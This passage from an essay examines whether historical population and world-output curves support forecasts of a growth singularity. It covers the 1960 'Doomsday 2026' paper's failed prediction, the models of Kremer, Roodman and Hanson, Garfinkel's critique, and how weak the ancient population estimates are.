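They wrote that Charlemagne, had he known the formula and the population evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years. Elizabeth I could have done it to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. That would mean the curve had given roughly the same date for over a thousand years, but they gave no working, and modern data suggest otherwise. When Yakovenko fitted a similar curve to population up to 1700, it reached infinity in 3130, eleven centuries after 2026. His equation has an extra term and his data are different, so he did not repeat their test exactly.

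The authors considered their own extrapolation safer because 2026 lay only 4% beyond their last data point, counting from the time of Christ. They thought this let them predict the date to within about ten years. But growth in their equation depends on the number of people, and the population had to go from about 3 billion to infinity within that last 4%. Measured by population, they were extrapolating very far outside their data.

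They also ran the formula backwards for fun, and found that it put the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. They said this was because the assumption of communication loses its meaning in the distant past. So they accepted that the formula stops working when its mechanism does, but did not apply the same caution to the future.

It is hard to say whether "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" was a projection or a forecast. Its subtitle includes a condition ("if it grows as it has grown"), and TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* listed several more, including no nuclear war and an unlimited food supply. But the paper also concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations. It said that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death."

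The paper was partly a warning. It proposed a "peoplo-stat", a way of holding the population steady at a chosen level, and calculated that this meant roughly halving the birth rate, to an average of just over two children per family. The failed prediction is hard to defend as a warning that worked, because birth rates fell without a world authority to regulate them. The paper predicted that control would be extraordinarily difficult, and nothing in its equation implied that birth rates would fall without it. A 2024 Wall Street Journal article, quoted by Yakovenko, reported that world fertility would soon drop below the level that keeps population constant, or might already have done so.

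### How the formula compares with actual population

The table compares the formula's figures with United Nations population estimates, in billions. The formula's figures are for the start of each year and the United Nations' are for the middle, which makes little difference except in the last row.

| Year | Formula | United Nations estimate | Error in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 12% too low |
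| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 12% too high |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 55% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3.4 times the estimate |

For three decades after its data ended, the formula was about as accurate as one might expect of a serious population estimate. Its figure for 1994 almost exactly matched the estimate of about 5.6 billion in Moffett (1994), but after that it failed completely.

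The good match in the early 1990s was partly luck, though. Population had been above the formula's prediction, and the prediction was now overtaking it. During the 1990s, the predicted population grew by 37%, while the actual population grew by 16%. Comparing growth rates would have revealed the problem much earlier, because the actual rate peaked around 1970, only about ten years after the paper came out, while the predicted rate kept rising. Roodman's curve has the same weakness, since it stays close to the level of GWP but overstates its recent growth.

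The world reached four billion people in 1974, five billion in 1987 and seven billion in 2011, according to Quaker Earthcare Witness (2021), so each billion took 12 or 13 years. By contrast, the population in the formula grows from seven to eight billion in about three and a half years.

### Critics, supporters and demographers

In March 1961, *Science* published eleven pages of letters from Robertson, Bond and colleagues, with the authors' reply, under the title *Doomsday*. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says critics objected to the formula's exotic prediction, its lack of a supporting model and its suspicious simplicity. The second complaint seems a bit unfair, since the authors did propose a mechanism. But they never measured how strong the human coalition was or how it affected births and deaths. They tested only whether total population followed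 the curve, which it might have done for other reasons.

*"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*, an article by the same team, returned to the dispute in April 1962. The distinction only partly defends the 1960 paper. If the 1960 formula was just a projection, the arithmetic was fine and the failure doesn't count against it. But then the claims about Charlemagne, Napoleon and a ten-year margin make little sense, because they concern how accurately someone could predict a real event.

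The formula's supporters had some reason to feel vindicated in the following decades. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the later exchanges, including James Serrin's 1975 article *Is Doomsday on Target?* and Umpleby's own *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* from 1987. Population was ahead of the formula by about half a billion people in 1975 and a third of a billion in 1987. In 1990 Umpleby compared the dispute to a scientific revolution, arguing that demographers assumed stability while the natural scientists observed instability. By then the population growth rate had been falling for about twenty years.

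The physicist Fowler also missed the change, and in *Binary Population Growth Processes* (1983) still described population growth as proportional to the square of the population, which is the hyperbolic pattern. A decade or two of slower growth at the end of centuries of data may hardly affect a single equation fitted to all of it.

Demographers' projections from the late 1980s and 1990s now look much more accurate than the formula's. *Apocalypse juggernaut, goodbye* (2010) cites a World Bank working paper from October 1988, which projected that population growth would fall from 1.7% a year to less than 1% by 2025. Growth has fallen to about that level. The formula gives a growth rate of 2.6% for 1988 and more than 50% by the start of 2025.

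Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997) reported a study projecting that population would reach perhaps 10.6 billion over the next 80 years and probably never double again. The formula implied a doubling by 2012. It is too early to judge the 80-year figure, but growth has slowed, as the study projected.

The demographers had an advantage because they treated births and deaths separately, not because their mathematics was better. They could include a fall in family size when they saw one coming, whereas the 1960 equation combines births and deaths into a single rate that can only rise as population grows. This does not mean that demographers always forecast well, or that their figures from 1960 would have been more accurate than the formula in 1975.

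### Yakovenko's re-examination

Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, refitted the curve using population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that no single equation fits the whole record and divided it into four periods. The last column shows the 2023 population implied by each pattern, compared with the actual figure of 8.06 billion.

| Period | Pattern of growth | Date of infinity | Population in 2023 if it had continued |
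|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–3000 BCE | Exponential | None | Under 0.3 billion |
| 3000 BCE–1700 CE | Mildly superexponential | 3130 | 0.8 billion |
| 1700–2000 | Close to hyperbolic | 2030 | 37 billion |
| After 2000 | Slowing towards a peak in 2030 | None | 8.0 billion |

Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700, when the number of people added each year rose to roughly four times the old pattern, to the Industrial Revolution and the use of fossil fuels. That change contradicts the 1960 paper's description of growth as following one law for two thousand years, even though he regards his own date of 2030 as confirming the paper's prediction of 2026.

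That confirmation is weaker than it looks. To fit the recent slowdown, he rounds off the hyperbolic curve so that it reaches a peak instead of infinity. The rounding works only if the original curve has an early singularity, and he acknowledges that this pushes the date to 2030. Curves with dates of 2040 or 2050 also fit the data up to 2000 reasonably well, as Johansen and Sornette had found.

The slowdown also seems to have begun well before 2000. With the parameters he gives, the unrounded curve implies 8.5 billion people in 2000, when the actual population was about 6.2 billion. The gap is easy to miss on his graph because he plots one divided by population, which makes modern figures very small. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* looks at growth rates instead and dates the change to about six decades ago.

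He attributes the slowdown to the limited length of human life, which keeps growth from speeding up forever. In the hyperbolic pattern, the time the population would take to grow by a factor of about 2.7 at its current rate equals the time left before the curve reaches infinity. Three hundred years before that point, for example, it is 300 years. He argues that this growth time cannot fall much below a human lifetime, and its minimum in his fitted curve is 64 years.

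This is a sensible reason to expect some limit, but the shape of the peak and decline comes from a mathematical method that physicists use to remove infinities, and the method doesn't take birth rates into account. The rounded curve is nearly symmetrical around its peak, so it shows population falling from 8.23 billion in 2030 to 5.82 billion by 2062, roughly its level in the late 1990s. The United Nations expects population to peak in the mid-2080s.

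The world's population may already have passed Yakovenko's maximum of 8.23 billion. It was 8.06 billion in 2023, and would have passed the maximum by the end of 2025 even if it grew by only 70 million a year, well below the average of the previous decade. Yakovenko allows that the decline might come a decade or two late. Such a delay would be minuscule on the scale of human history, as he says, but that much uncertainty makes the date of little use to anyone planning for the next twenty years.

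### Why the error range and the mechanism did not help

The 5.5-year error, like Roodman's range around 2047, depended on the equation holding, so it could not include the chance that the process would change. The 1960 paper gave the exponent as 0.990 ± 0.009, and that error was also misleadingly small. According to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, later researchers with more data reported values from about 0.7 to 1.

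Restarting the formula from the growth rate at different times also shows the change. The formula gives the years left as 0.99 divided by the growth rate. The astronomer von Hoerner used a similar relationship in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (1975). *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018) recounts that his result was about 54 years from 1972, which again gives 2026. The World Bank's 1.7% for the late 1980s gives 58 years, and average growth of about 1.2% from 2011 to 2023 gives more than 80. So the time left grew by almost thirty years over four decades, when it should have shrunk by about forty.

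Johansen and Sornette would reply that a singularity only marks a coming change of regime, and population growth has changed. This reply has some merit. The Christian Century's *The future of homo sapiens* points out that early in 2026 the formula has population doubling in six months, less time than a pregnancy takes. Anyone who understood this in 1960 could safely have concluded that the pattern would end before 2026. But it ended more than fifty years before then, with a slowdown instead of a catastrophe. Used in this way, a singularity gives the latest date by which a pattern must break, but not the actual date or what will follow.

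Part of the paper's idea of a "coalition against nature" has held up well, since technology did allow the world to feed far more people than in 1960. But the equation also needed better living conditions to keep raising births relative to deaths, and this stopped happening as richer societies had smaller families. The idea left out how many children people would choose to have. The equation's good fit to past data could not reveal this omission, because those choices had made little difference for most of the previous two thousand years.

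## Does the growth curve have a causal mechanism behind it?

The growth curve has a causal mechanism behind it for most of the period the data cover. Economists can derive an accelerating curve from a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas and better technology supports more people. But the loop weakened in the twentieth century as families became smaller, and the mechanism doesn't predict when it might recover.

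Kremer's 1993 model partly answers the charge that the curve is only a fit. Von Foerster and his colleagues chose their equation in 1960 with little justification beyond the idea of a human coalition against nature. Kremer derived an equation of the same form from assumptions about technology and people. He already knew that this form fitted the data, so the fit doesn't count as a successful prediction, but his assumptions can be tested in other ways.

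### How more people lead to faster growth

Kremer's simplest model begins with output, which depends on technology (A), the number of people (p) and a fixed amount of land:

output = A × p^α × land^(1−α)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. Because land is fixed, doubling the population less than doubles output, so income per person falls.

The model also assumes that income per person stays near subsistence, an idea that goes back to Thomas Malthus. When an invention raises income, the population grows until income is back where it started. If α is two-thirds, each 1% rise in population lowers income per person by about a third of a percent. A 1% improvement in technology therefore supports about 3% more people at the same income.

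The remaining assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. An idea costs the same to invent whether ten people or ten million use it, so twice as many people improve everyone's technology at twice the rate:

growth rate of technology = g × p

where g is research productivity per person. Population grows 1 ÷ (1 − α) times as fast as technology, which gives:

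growth rate of population = g × p ÷ (1 − α)

This is hyperbolic growth in the strict sense, with B = 1, because doubling the population doubles its growth rate. While income stayed near subsistence, total output rose in proportion to population, so gross world product (GWP) followed the same pattern.

The value of B depends on how ideas build on each other. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, B falls to about two-thirds. Growth still accelerates, but the singularity comes at a different time.

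In Kremer's data, population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people. At today's population of about eight billion, that pattern would mean growth of more than 4% a year, but the actual rate is below 1%.

He also considered a rival explanation, in which technology speeds up its own growth and population has no effect on it. With suitable numbers, this produces the same curve, so a good fit to the population record cannot show which explanation is right. He rejected the rival because it implies that technology should have grown eight times as fast once its level doubled after the Second World War, and nothing like that happened. He conceded that the relationship might have changed recently, but found this less plausible.

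### A test on isolated regions

Kremer argues that even if more people mean more ideas, India and China need not have the world's best technology, because ideas cross borders. Belgium is rich because it can use technology from everywhere, not because it invented most of it. A fair test of the theory therefore has to compare places that could not learn from each other.

Around 10,000 BCE, at the end of the last ice age, melting ice raised the seas and flooded land bridges, which nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If these regions all started with similar technology and equally dense populations, the larger ones had more people and so should have advanced faster. The table compares Kremer's estimates of population density around 1500 CE with the densities his equation implies.

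| Region | Land (million km²) | People (millions) | People per km² | Density from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even some mainland tools, including boomerangs and stone tools with handles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology did not depend on population, the chance of the four inhabited regions ranking in this order would be one in 24,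 or one in 120 with Flinders Island included.

Those odds hold only if every ranking is equally likely when population doesn't matter. But a larger landmass may also have more kinds of crops and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking. Four or five cases are too few to separate these explanations.

Kremer's model fits the regions' population densities less well than their ranking. He chose research productivity to match the Old World, and the equation then gives the Americas only about a sixth of their estimated density. The chosen productivity is also about six times higher than his world population series implies. He can reduce the American shortfall by assuming a larger population in 10,000 BCE and treating sub-Saharan Africa separately from the rest of the Old World, which raises the American figure to about 0.2. Tasmania may have been as densely populated as mainland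 Australia, though much of Australia is desert. Kremer calls some of the assumptions "heroic" and the data poor.

The test is modest evidence that larger connected populations innovate faster. It does little to support a particular value of B, which is needed to date the arrival of transformative AI.

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested the Malthusian part of the loop separately. They used differences between countries to test whether better technology before industrialisation led to more people or to richer people. Places with better land and technology had denser populations, but the effects on living standards were only temporary. This is fairly good support for an assumption that Kremer's derivation needs.

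### What happens when output feeds every input

Modern economies also depend on capital, such as factories and machines, and on human capital, meaning people's skills and education. Roodman shows that his one-variable equation is a special case of standard growth models, provided output can be reinvested in every input, including labour and technology.

His example starts with one unit each of labour, capital, human capital and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and human capital doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. Reinvestment is now four times as large, so each input rises from 2 units to 6. Tripling all four inputs multiplies output by nine, from 4 to 36.

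The next table continues his arithmetic for another generation and adds a version in which technology never improves.

| Generation | Units of each input | Output if technology also grows | Output if technology stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |

The second column applies only to the economy with improving technology. With technology fixed, more workers and machines only duplicate the existing economy, so output doubles each generation. Improving technology makes all the other inputs more productive at once, so growth accelerates.

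Robert Solow's influential model of the 1950s avoids the explosion by assuming, without explaining why, that labour and technology each grow at a fixed rate regardless of output. Output can still be invested in more machines, but extra machines for the same number of workers add less and less. Growth then settles at a steady pace that depends on the assumed growth rates of labour and technology.

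Roodman objects that this builds constant growth into the model. Over the long run, it is hard to believe that a society's wealth has no effect on how much research it does. Roodman also notes that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per person kept growing at a similar rate, so population growth does not seem to explain steady growth either. This is a good reason not to treat steady growth as the prediction of a well-established theory.

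However, explosive growth also depends on an assumption. Roodman's model produces it by removing a restriction that prevents it in Solow's model, which belongs to the same mathematical family. That restriction may be unrealistic over 10,000 years but still be a reasonable approximation for the next fifty.

The fitted curve also differs from these models in that it tracks only GWP. Kremer can reduce his model to one variable because population in it adjusts quickly enough to keep income near subsistence. Roodman shows that a model with several inputs also behaves like a one-variable equation as it approaches a singularity, because all the exploding inputs then accelerate together. Kremer's condition clearly does not hold today, and relying on Roodman's result would mean assuming that the economy is approaching a singularity, which the curve was supposed to help determine.

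An economy may not keep booming even when output feeds every input. In Roodman's simulation with exhaustible natural resources, the economy collapses. In his main simulation, where resources are a fixed input with a small share in production, growth explodes. The two simulations differ only in the renewal rate of resources and the damage that production does to them.

### What the demographic transition changed

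The loop requires extra output to lead to extra people, which stopped happening with the demographic transition. According to Galor (2012), the transition has spread across the world since the end of the nineteenth century, reversing an unprecedented rise in population growth. Between the early 1950s and the late 2010s, births per woman worldwide fell from about 5 to about 2.5.

In Kremer's fuller model, the process that makes population growth accelerate also ends the acceleration. As population rises, technology improves faster, until people can no longer multiply quickly enough to use up the gains and income per person rises. Once income passes a certain level, people have fewer children, perhaps because their time has become more valuable or because they spend more on each child's education.

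Kremer's model explains why the 1960 population curve failed, but he did not predict the failure. He was writing in 1993, after birth rates had been falling for decades, and he built their decline at high incomes into the model.

Growth after the transition depends on how hard it is to find new ideas. The economist Charles Jones argued that past discoveries probably make further percentage gains harder, and Kremer allows for this but doesn't settle whether it is true. If Jones is right, technology can keep growing at a steady rate only if the population also keeps growing, and with a constant population, progress would gradually slow.

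Smaller families may not remove the explosion altogether, because output can still fund research, machines and education. Roodman derives a test that adds up the contributions of all the inputs that output can expand, giving technology less weight if research gets harder as technology advances. The economy tends to explode if the total is above 1, and growth can settle down if it is below 1. The table applies his formula to his example economy under two assumptions about research.

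| How fast research gets harder | Output can add workers | Population grows independently of output |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (−0.5) | 1.57, can explode | 1.29, can explode |
| Quickly (−3) | 1.15, can explode | 0.86, settles down |

The numbers in brackets measure how earlier discoveries affect later ones. At −0.5, doubling the level of technology reduces the further advance from a given research budget by about 30%; at −3, the reduction is seven-eighths. Roodman uses −0.5 as an illustration and gets −3 by adapting estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues for American research between 1930 and 2015.

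If research gets harder as quickly as those estimates suggest, this economy explodes only if output and labour are linked, and otherwise grows steadily. If research gets harder slowly, the economy can explode even without the link. But that result is hard to take literally, because it requires output to keep adding to people's skills without limit, however few people there are.

The table also helps explain Karnofsky's view that AI could restart the loop by making labour something that output can buy. With the American estimate for research, this change would move the economy from 0.86 to 1.15 in the table, and growth could become explosive again.

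I think this is a much better argument for taking explosive growth seriously than the fitted curve is. But the calculation treats labour as a single input, so it assumes that machines can replace people throughout production, including research. Models of AI automation address the harder case, where machines can do only some of the work. The growth record contains no evidence about whether technology will ever allow machines to do all of it.

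### The same history without a singularity

Other economists have explained the long acceleration with models that end in steady growth. The best known is the unified growth theory of Galor and Weil (1999), whose *Population, Technology, and Growth* covers all of economic history in one model. Their economy begins in a Malthusian period, in which technology improves slowly and population growth prevents any lasting rise in income. Technology then improves faster, and population growth uses up only part of the gains. Finally, the economy goes through a demographic transition, after which higher incomes no longer lead to larger families.

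The changes arise within Galor and Weil's model. A larger and better-educated population improves technology faster, and faster technological change makes education more valuable. Parents respond by having fewer children and investing more in each. Population growth slows or even becomes negative, while income per person continues to rise quickly. Up to the transition, the model works much like Kremer's loop, but afterwards growth depends more on education and less on population size.

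*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) models people who divide their time between earning money and raising children. When wages are very low, a pay rise leaves more to spend after buying food, so people have more children. When wages are high, raising children means giving up more earnings, so people have fewer. In the long run, income per person grows at a rate proportional to population growth, so faster growth would need a faster-growing population or some change outside the model.

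Jones also estimates why new ideas became more plentiful. In his simulation, the number of new ideas each year rises about 110,000-fold between 25,000 BCE and the twentieth century. The larger population accounts for a factor of 108, and the effect of past discoveries on later ones for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 245 comes from better rewards for inventors, through property rights and similar institutions. If that is even roughly right, a curve that depends only on the size of the economy leaves out the largest influence on the pace of invention.

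These models do not show that the singularity is wrong, because economists designed them to reproduce a history that was already known. Jones adds changes in property rights and a temporary fall in productivity to match the population data exactly. The models also don't provide independent evidence about ancient populations, because Jones takes his figures from Kremer. They assume that people do the work, so they can't show what would happen if machines could replace people.

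Richer models such as Galor and Weil's show that accelerating growth in the past is compatible with steady growth in the future. Roodman accepts that these models explain the industrial revolution and the recent period of slow, steady growth better than his own does. Those are the two periods his curve fits worst, and the recent one matters most for a projection that starts today.

The loop could continue without producing a singularity. In 1988, the demographer Ronald Lee published a model in which population and technology speed each other up, much as they do in Kremer's later version. But Roodman points out that growth in Lee's equations can keep accelerating forever without ever reaching infinity. Kremer's version made a singularity possible again by changing how strongly growth responds to size. People and technology reinforce each other in both models, so that feedback alone is not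 enough to justify a finite date.

### Why the loop does not give a date

The causal models support the claim that growth is likely to accelerate if economies can once again turn more output into more labour and research does not get harder too quickly. How soon growth would become explosive depends on details that economists do not know well.

Roodman ran a simulation twice, changing only the initial amounts of technology, capital and human capital. He chose 0.03117 as one starting value for all three so that the economy would explode at a realistic date, around 1800. With each at 0.03107, the economy never took off, even though the two values differ by only about 0.3% and historians could not estimate Stone Age technology that precisely.

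Jones similarly found that, for a range of assumptions, something like an industrial revolution is inevitable in his model, but its timing is very sensitive to the details. Without the large improvements in property rights that he estimates for the twentieth century, it would have come more than 300 years later. Someone could therefore be right about the mechanism and the outcome but still be wrong about the date by centuries.

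The same problem affects projections from the present. Roodman gives an approximate formula that links the growth exponent B to how quickly research gets harder, assuming that output feeds every input. His fit to GWP gives a B of about 0.55, which implies that research has not become harder over the long run. B is about 0.39 if research gets harder slowly (−0.5), and about 0.15 with the estimate based on American data (−3). For an economy growing at 3% a year, a smooth curve with these values of B would reach infinity in about 60, 85 or 220 years, respectively. All three projections rely on the same mechanism and assume that output already feeds every input.

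If AI restores the loop, that assumption fails, because the acceleration cannot begin until the machines exist. The new loop might also run at a very different speed. Children take many years to grow up, while the time needed to add AI workers would depend on how quickly companies could build computers and power stations. The old values of B and s describe an economy in which people did the research, and there is no particular reason to expect AI systems to share them. To date an explosion with these models, a forecaster would first have to estimate when AI could replace human labour, which is the date the curve was supposed to provide.

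## Do other curves fit the historical record as well?

At least one alternative, Hanson's sequence of separate growth phases, fits the historical record better than a simple hyperbolic curve does, though it has more adjustable parameters. It also dates the next acceleration much less precisely. Estimates for ancient times are too rough to show which description is right, or even whether growth sped up between the start of farming and about 1500.

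### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson models the world economy as several economies growing side by side, each at its own constant rate. In his simplest version, world product is their sum. Suppose a slow economy starts at size 1,000 and doubles every 1,000 years, while a fast one starts at size 1 and doubles every century. After 500 years, the fast economy is only about 2% of the total. By year 1,200, it is the larger of the two, and total growth is several times faster than at the start. A historian looking at the total would see a revolution, even though each economy's growth rate stayed constant.

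Hanson needed four of these terms, or "modes", to match the record well. One of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no obvious historical meaning and seemed to be there only to smooth the change from farming to industry. His preferred version drops it and combines the other three with a formula from economics:

combined output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the old and new modes. When a is 1, this is ordinary addition. A larger a makes the switch between modes sharper, and an a close to 0 makes it very slow. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He suggests that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

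| Mode | Doubling time (sum of four) | Overtakes older modes | Doubling time (preferred version) | Overtakes older modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | – | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

He fitted both versions to the logarithms of world product at 54 dates over two million years. The average error was 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the preferred version. The best hyperbolic curve had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004.

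Each of Hanson's versions has eight adjustable parameters. Every mode needs a size and a growth rate, and the preferred version needs two more parameters for the transitions. A simple hyperbola has two or three. Extra parameters always allow a closer fit, but they probably don't explain the whole difference. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a standard penalty for extra parameters, six more are justified with 54 data points if they cut the typical error by about a fifth, and Hanson's cut it by more than four-fifths.

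That calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but Hanson's seem to come mainly from fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years. The hyperbola he used is also a weaker alternative than Roodman's model. In Roodman's model, random shocks have lasting effects, so the distance between history and one smooth line is not a fair measure of fit.

Hanson's preferred curve also has the same trouble with recent growth as Roodman's. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of almost 12% a year, and the curve puts today's economy partway through a very slow switch to that rate. From his estimates, growth should have been a little under 6% a year in 2020, and output should have risen about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019. Output actually doubled. (Hanson's data, which come mostly from Brad De Long, include extra growth for new kinds of goods. A similar allowance after 2000 would make the actual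 rise about 2.3-fold, which is still too low.)

### What the modes imply about a next one

Hanson predicts another growth mode by assuming that the next transition will resemble earlier ones in how much the doubling time shortens and how much the economy grows beforehand. In his preferred version, the doubling time halved between 7.2 and 7.9 times at each transition. Halving the current doubling time of 6.3 years that many times gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

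To date the next transition, he counts how many times world product doubled in each mode. It doubled 8.9 times under hunting and 7.6 times under farming. It had already doubled more than 9.2 times under industry, so two of his dates for the next transition, 1976 and 1996, were already in the past. He gets a later date, 2072, by counting the growth of animal brains before humans as an earlier mode, with about 16 doublings. He admits that brain size is not directly comparable with world product.

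The forecast of a doubling time measured in weeks relies on two economic transitions, one biological one, and some very uncertain prehistory. A mailing-list reply, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000), quotes the results of Hanson's version from March 2000, in which the hunting economy doubled every 130,000 years. By May he had replaced the oldest population figures, and the doubling time was 224,000 years. The farming and industrial modes hardly changed. The March version also had a slower mode before hunting, and the doubling time halved only 3.4 times between the two. If the industrial doubling time fell by the same factor, the next one would be about seven months instead of two weeks.

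One of the replacement figures may be badly wrong. Hanson used the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss's 1984 estimate of a population of half a million between 1 million and 500,000 BCE. Roodman points out that Weiss's own numbers for land area and population density multiply to 9.65 million.

Roodman also objects to the economics of the model. Taken literally, it implies that every later revolution had already begun among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago and had been growing unnoticed since. Hanson suggests, more plausibly, that a new mode is impossible until the economy is large enough, or that a larger economy has more chances to discover one. He did not build this into the equation he fitted. If he had, his model would have been closer to Roodman's, because a larger economy would make faster growth more likely in both.

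### Garfinkel's case against steady acceleration

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel tests the claim in Kremer's 1993 paper that growth was roughly hyperbolic, with a B of 1, from at least the start of farming until the twentieth century. He calls this the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis. He found very little sign that growth was already accelerating before the industrial revolution. He accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but thinks a single transition explains this at least as well as a trend going back thousands of years.

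Pre-industrial data are the best way to distinguish the two explanations, because both fit the industrial acceleration. Even if the growth rate was flat for millennia and then jumped once, a single equation fitted to the whole record would give an exponent B above zero. When Garfinkel fitted such an equation only to world population before 1700, the range for B was about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean plain exponential growth, so the pre-industrial data alone neither establish acceleration nor rule it out. Garfinkel gives the result little weight because he doesn't trust the data.

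He also used archaeological evidence that he believes economists had not analysed before. Archaeologists date old charcoal and bone from the carbon in them, and the number of dated remains from each period gives a rough idea of a region's population. These counts often have isolated bursts of growth between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, which archaeologists usually connect with the start of intensive farming in that region. A smooth world curve might therefore be an average of regional surges that happened at different times.

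The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Garfinkel's post, doubted that carbon dates can track changes in population growth when people are also changing how they live and what they leave behind. He noticed that the event supposed to have started the surge differed from region to region, and he thought random variation around a continuous trend would produce similar patterns. Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the carbon data were almost useless for this question.

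Garfinkel also doubts Kremer's explanation of growth. He found that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one of its key parameters is estimated from more recent data. After some reading on the history of agriculture, he also concluded that the model probably overstates the role of innovation. Farming economies could grow by clearing more land, keeping more draft animals and spreading existing crops, none of which requires a growing supply of new ideas.

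### Where the ancient figures come from

Garfinkel traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what seems to be one speculative paragraph in Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). De Long, Hanson and Roodman also rely on this book.

In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane (2021) examines how McEvedy and Jones arrived at their population estimates. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers, and he and Jones were frank about their guesswork. They wrote that there are almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages, but gave figures anyway. They made Afghanistan's population half of Iran's in every year before 1900. For 35% of countries, they assumed the same growth between the years 1 and 1000.

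Guinnane also worries about circularity. McEvedy and Jones often began with a view of what kind of economy a place had and worked out how many people it could support. Economists who use those population figures to measure economic growth may partly be measuring what McEvedy and Jones already believed about those economies.

He mainly criticizes studies that compare countries, including Ashraf and Galor's, so these studies support the Malthusian part of Kremer's loop less strongly than they first appear to. World totals avoid some of the problems he describes, such as economists splitting one regional estimate into several "countries". Independent errors in country estimates also partly cancel out in a total, but errors caused by a shared mistaken assumption do not.

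One of those assumptions affects the exact point in dispute. McEvedy and Jones put world population in 1 CE about 100 million below the accepted figure for 1000 CE, arguing that their estimate "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" they expected. In Roodman's data, that estimate is about 167 million people ($78 billion of output divided by $467 per person). The next table shows what changes if the true figure was 50% higher, keeping population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE and at the 421 million that Kremer's regional estimates give for 1500.

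| Population in 1 CE | Average doubling time, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Average doubling time, 1 CE to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 167 million | 1,900 years | 1,100 years |
| 250 million | 1,700 years | 2,000 years |

Growth speeds up after 1 CE with the lower figure and slows down slightly with the higher one. An error of this size is easily possible, since Roodman uses an uncertainty of ±75% for 1 CE, taken from HYDE, a widely used historical database. HYDE's uncertainty for 10,000 BCE is ±100%. Published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is not very reassuring, because they are often copied or adjusted from earlier ones.

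For the ancient period, output estimates add little information to population estimates. Roodman assumes an average income of $400 a year in 10,000 BCE and takes the figure for 1 CE, $467, from Angus Maddison, the economic historian whose work underlies most long-run GWP series. Between those dates, population rises about 42-fold and income per person by only 17%. Measured in doublings, population accounts for about 96% of the growth in GWP. The ancient part of the GWP curve is essentially the population series in dollars, so the two are not independent evidence of acceleration.

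Maddison's work also depends partly on the *Atlas*. According to Guinnane, Maddison revised only 23% of the country figures that overlap with McEvedy and Jones's for the year 1000, and 40% for 1500.

For years before 1500 that fall between Maddison's dates, Roodman assumes that income rose and fell with population. He acknowledges that this assumption can be wrong. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death, because fewer workers shared the same land. In Roodman's world series, income falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400.

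De Long's income series differs from Maddison's in ways that affect the shape of the curve. De Long found that between the early nineteenth century and about the Second World War, income per person was around $1,165 higher for each extra percentage point of population growth, and he used this relationship to estimate incomes as far back as 1 million BCE. Roodman doubts that a relationship from a period when incomes were rising above subsistence also holds for earlier periods. De Long estimates that income per person rose from $404 to $494 between 1 and 1000 CE, while Maddison estimates that it fell from $467 to $453.

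De Long also multiplied growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four, because ordinary statistics miss much of the benefit of new and better products. The concern is reasonable, but Roodman points out that products also improved before 1800. Adjusting only the last two centuries makes the modern acceleration look sharper.

Errors in the ancient data would not necessarily move Roodman's date of 2047 by much, since he found that rescaling the old figures changed it by only a few years. They matter more for whether to trust the equation. Much of the smooth curve's appeal is that it seems to describe 12,000 years of growth, but for most of those years nobody knows the growth rate well enough to check whether the curve fits.

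### Roodman's reply

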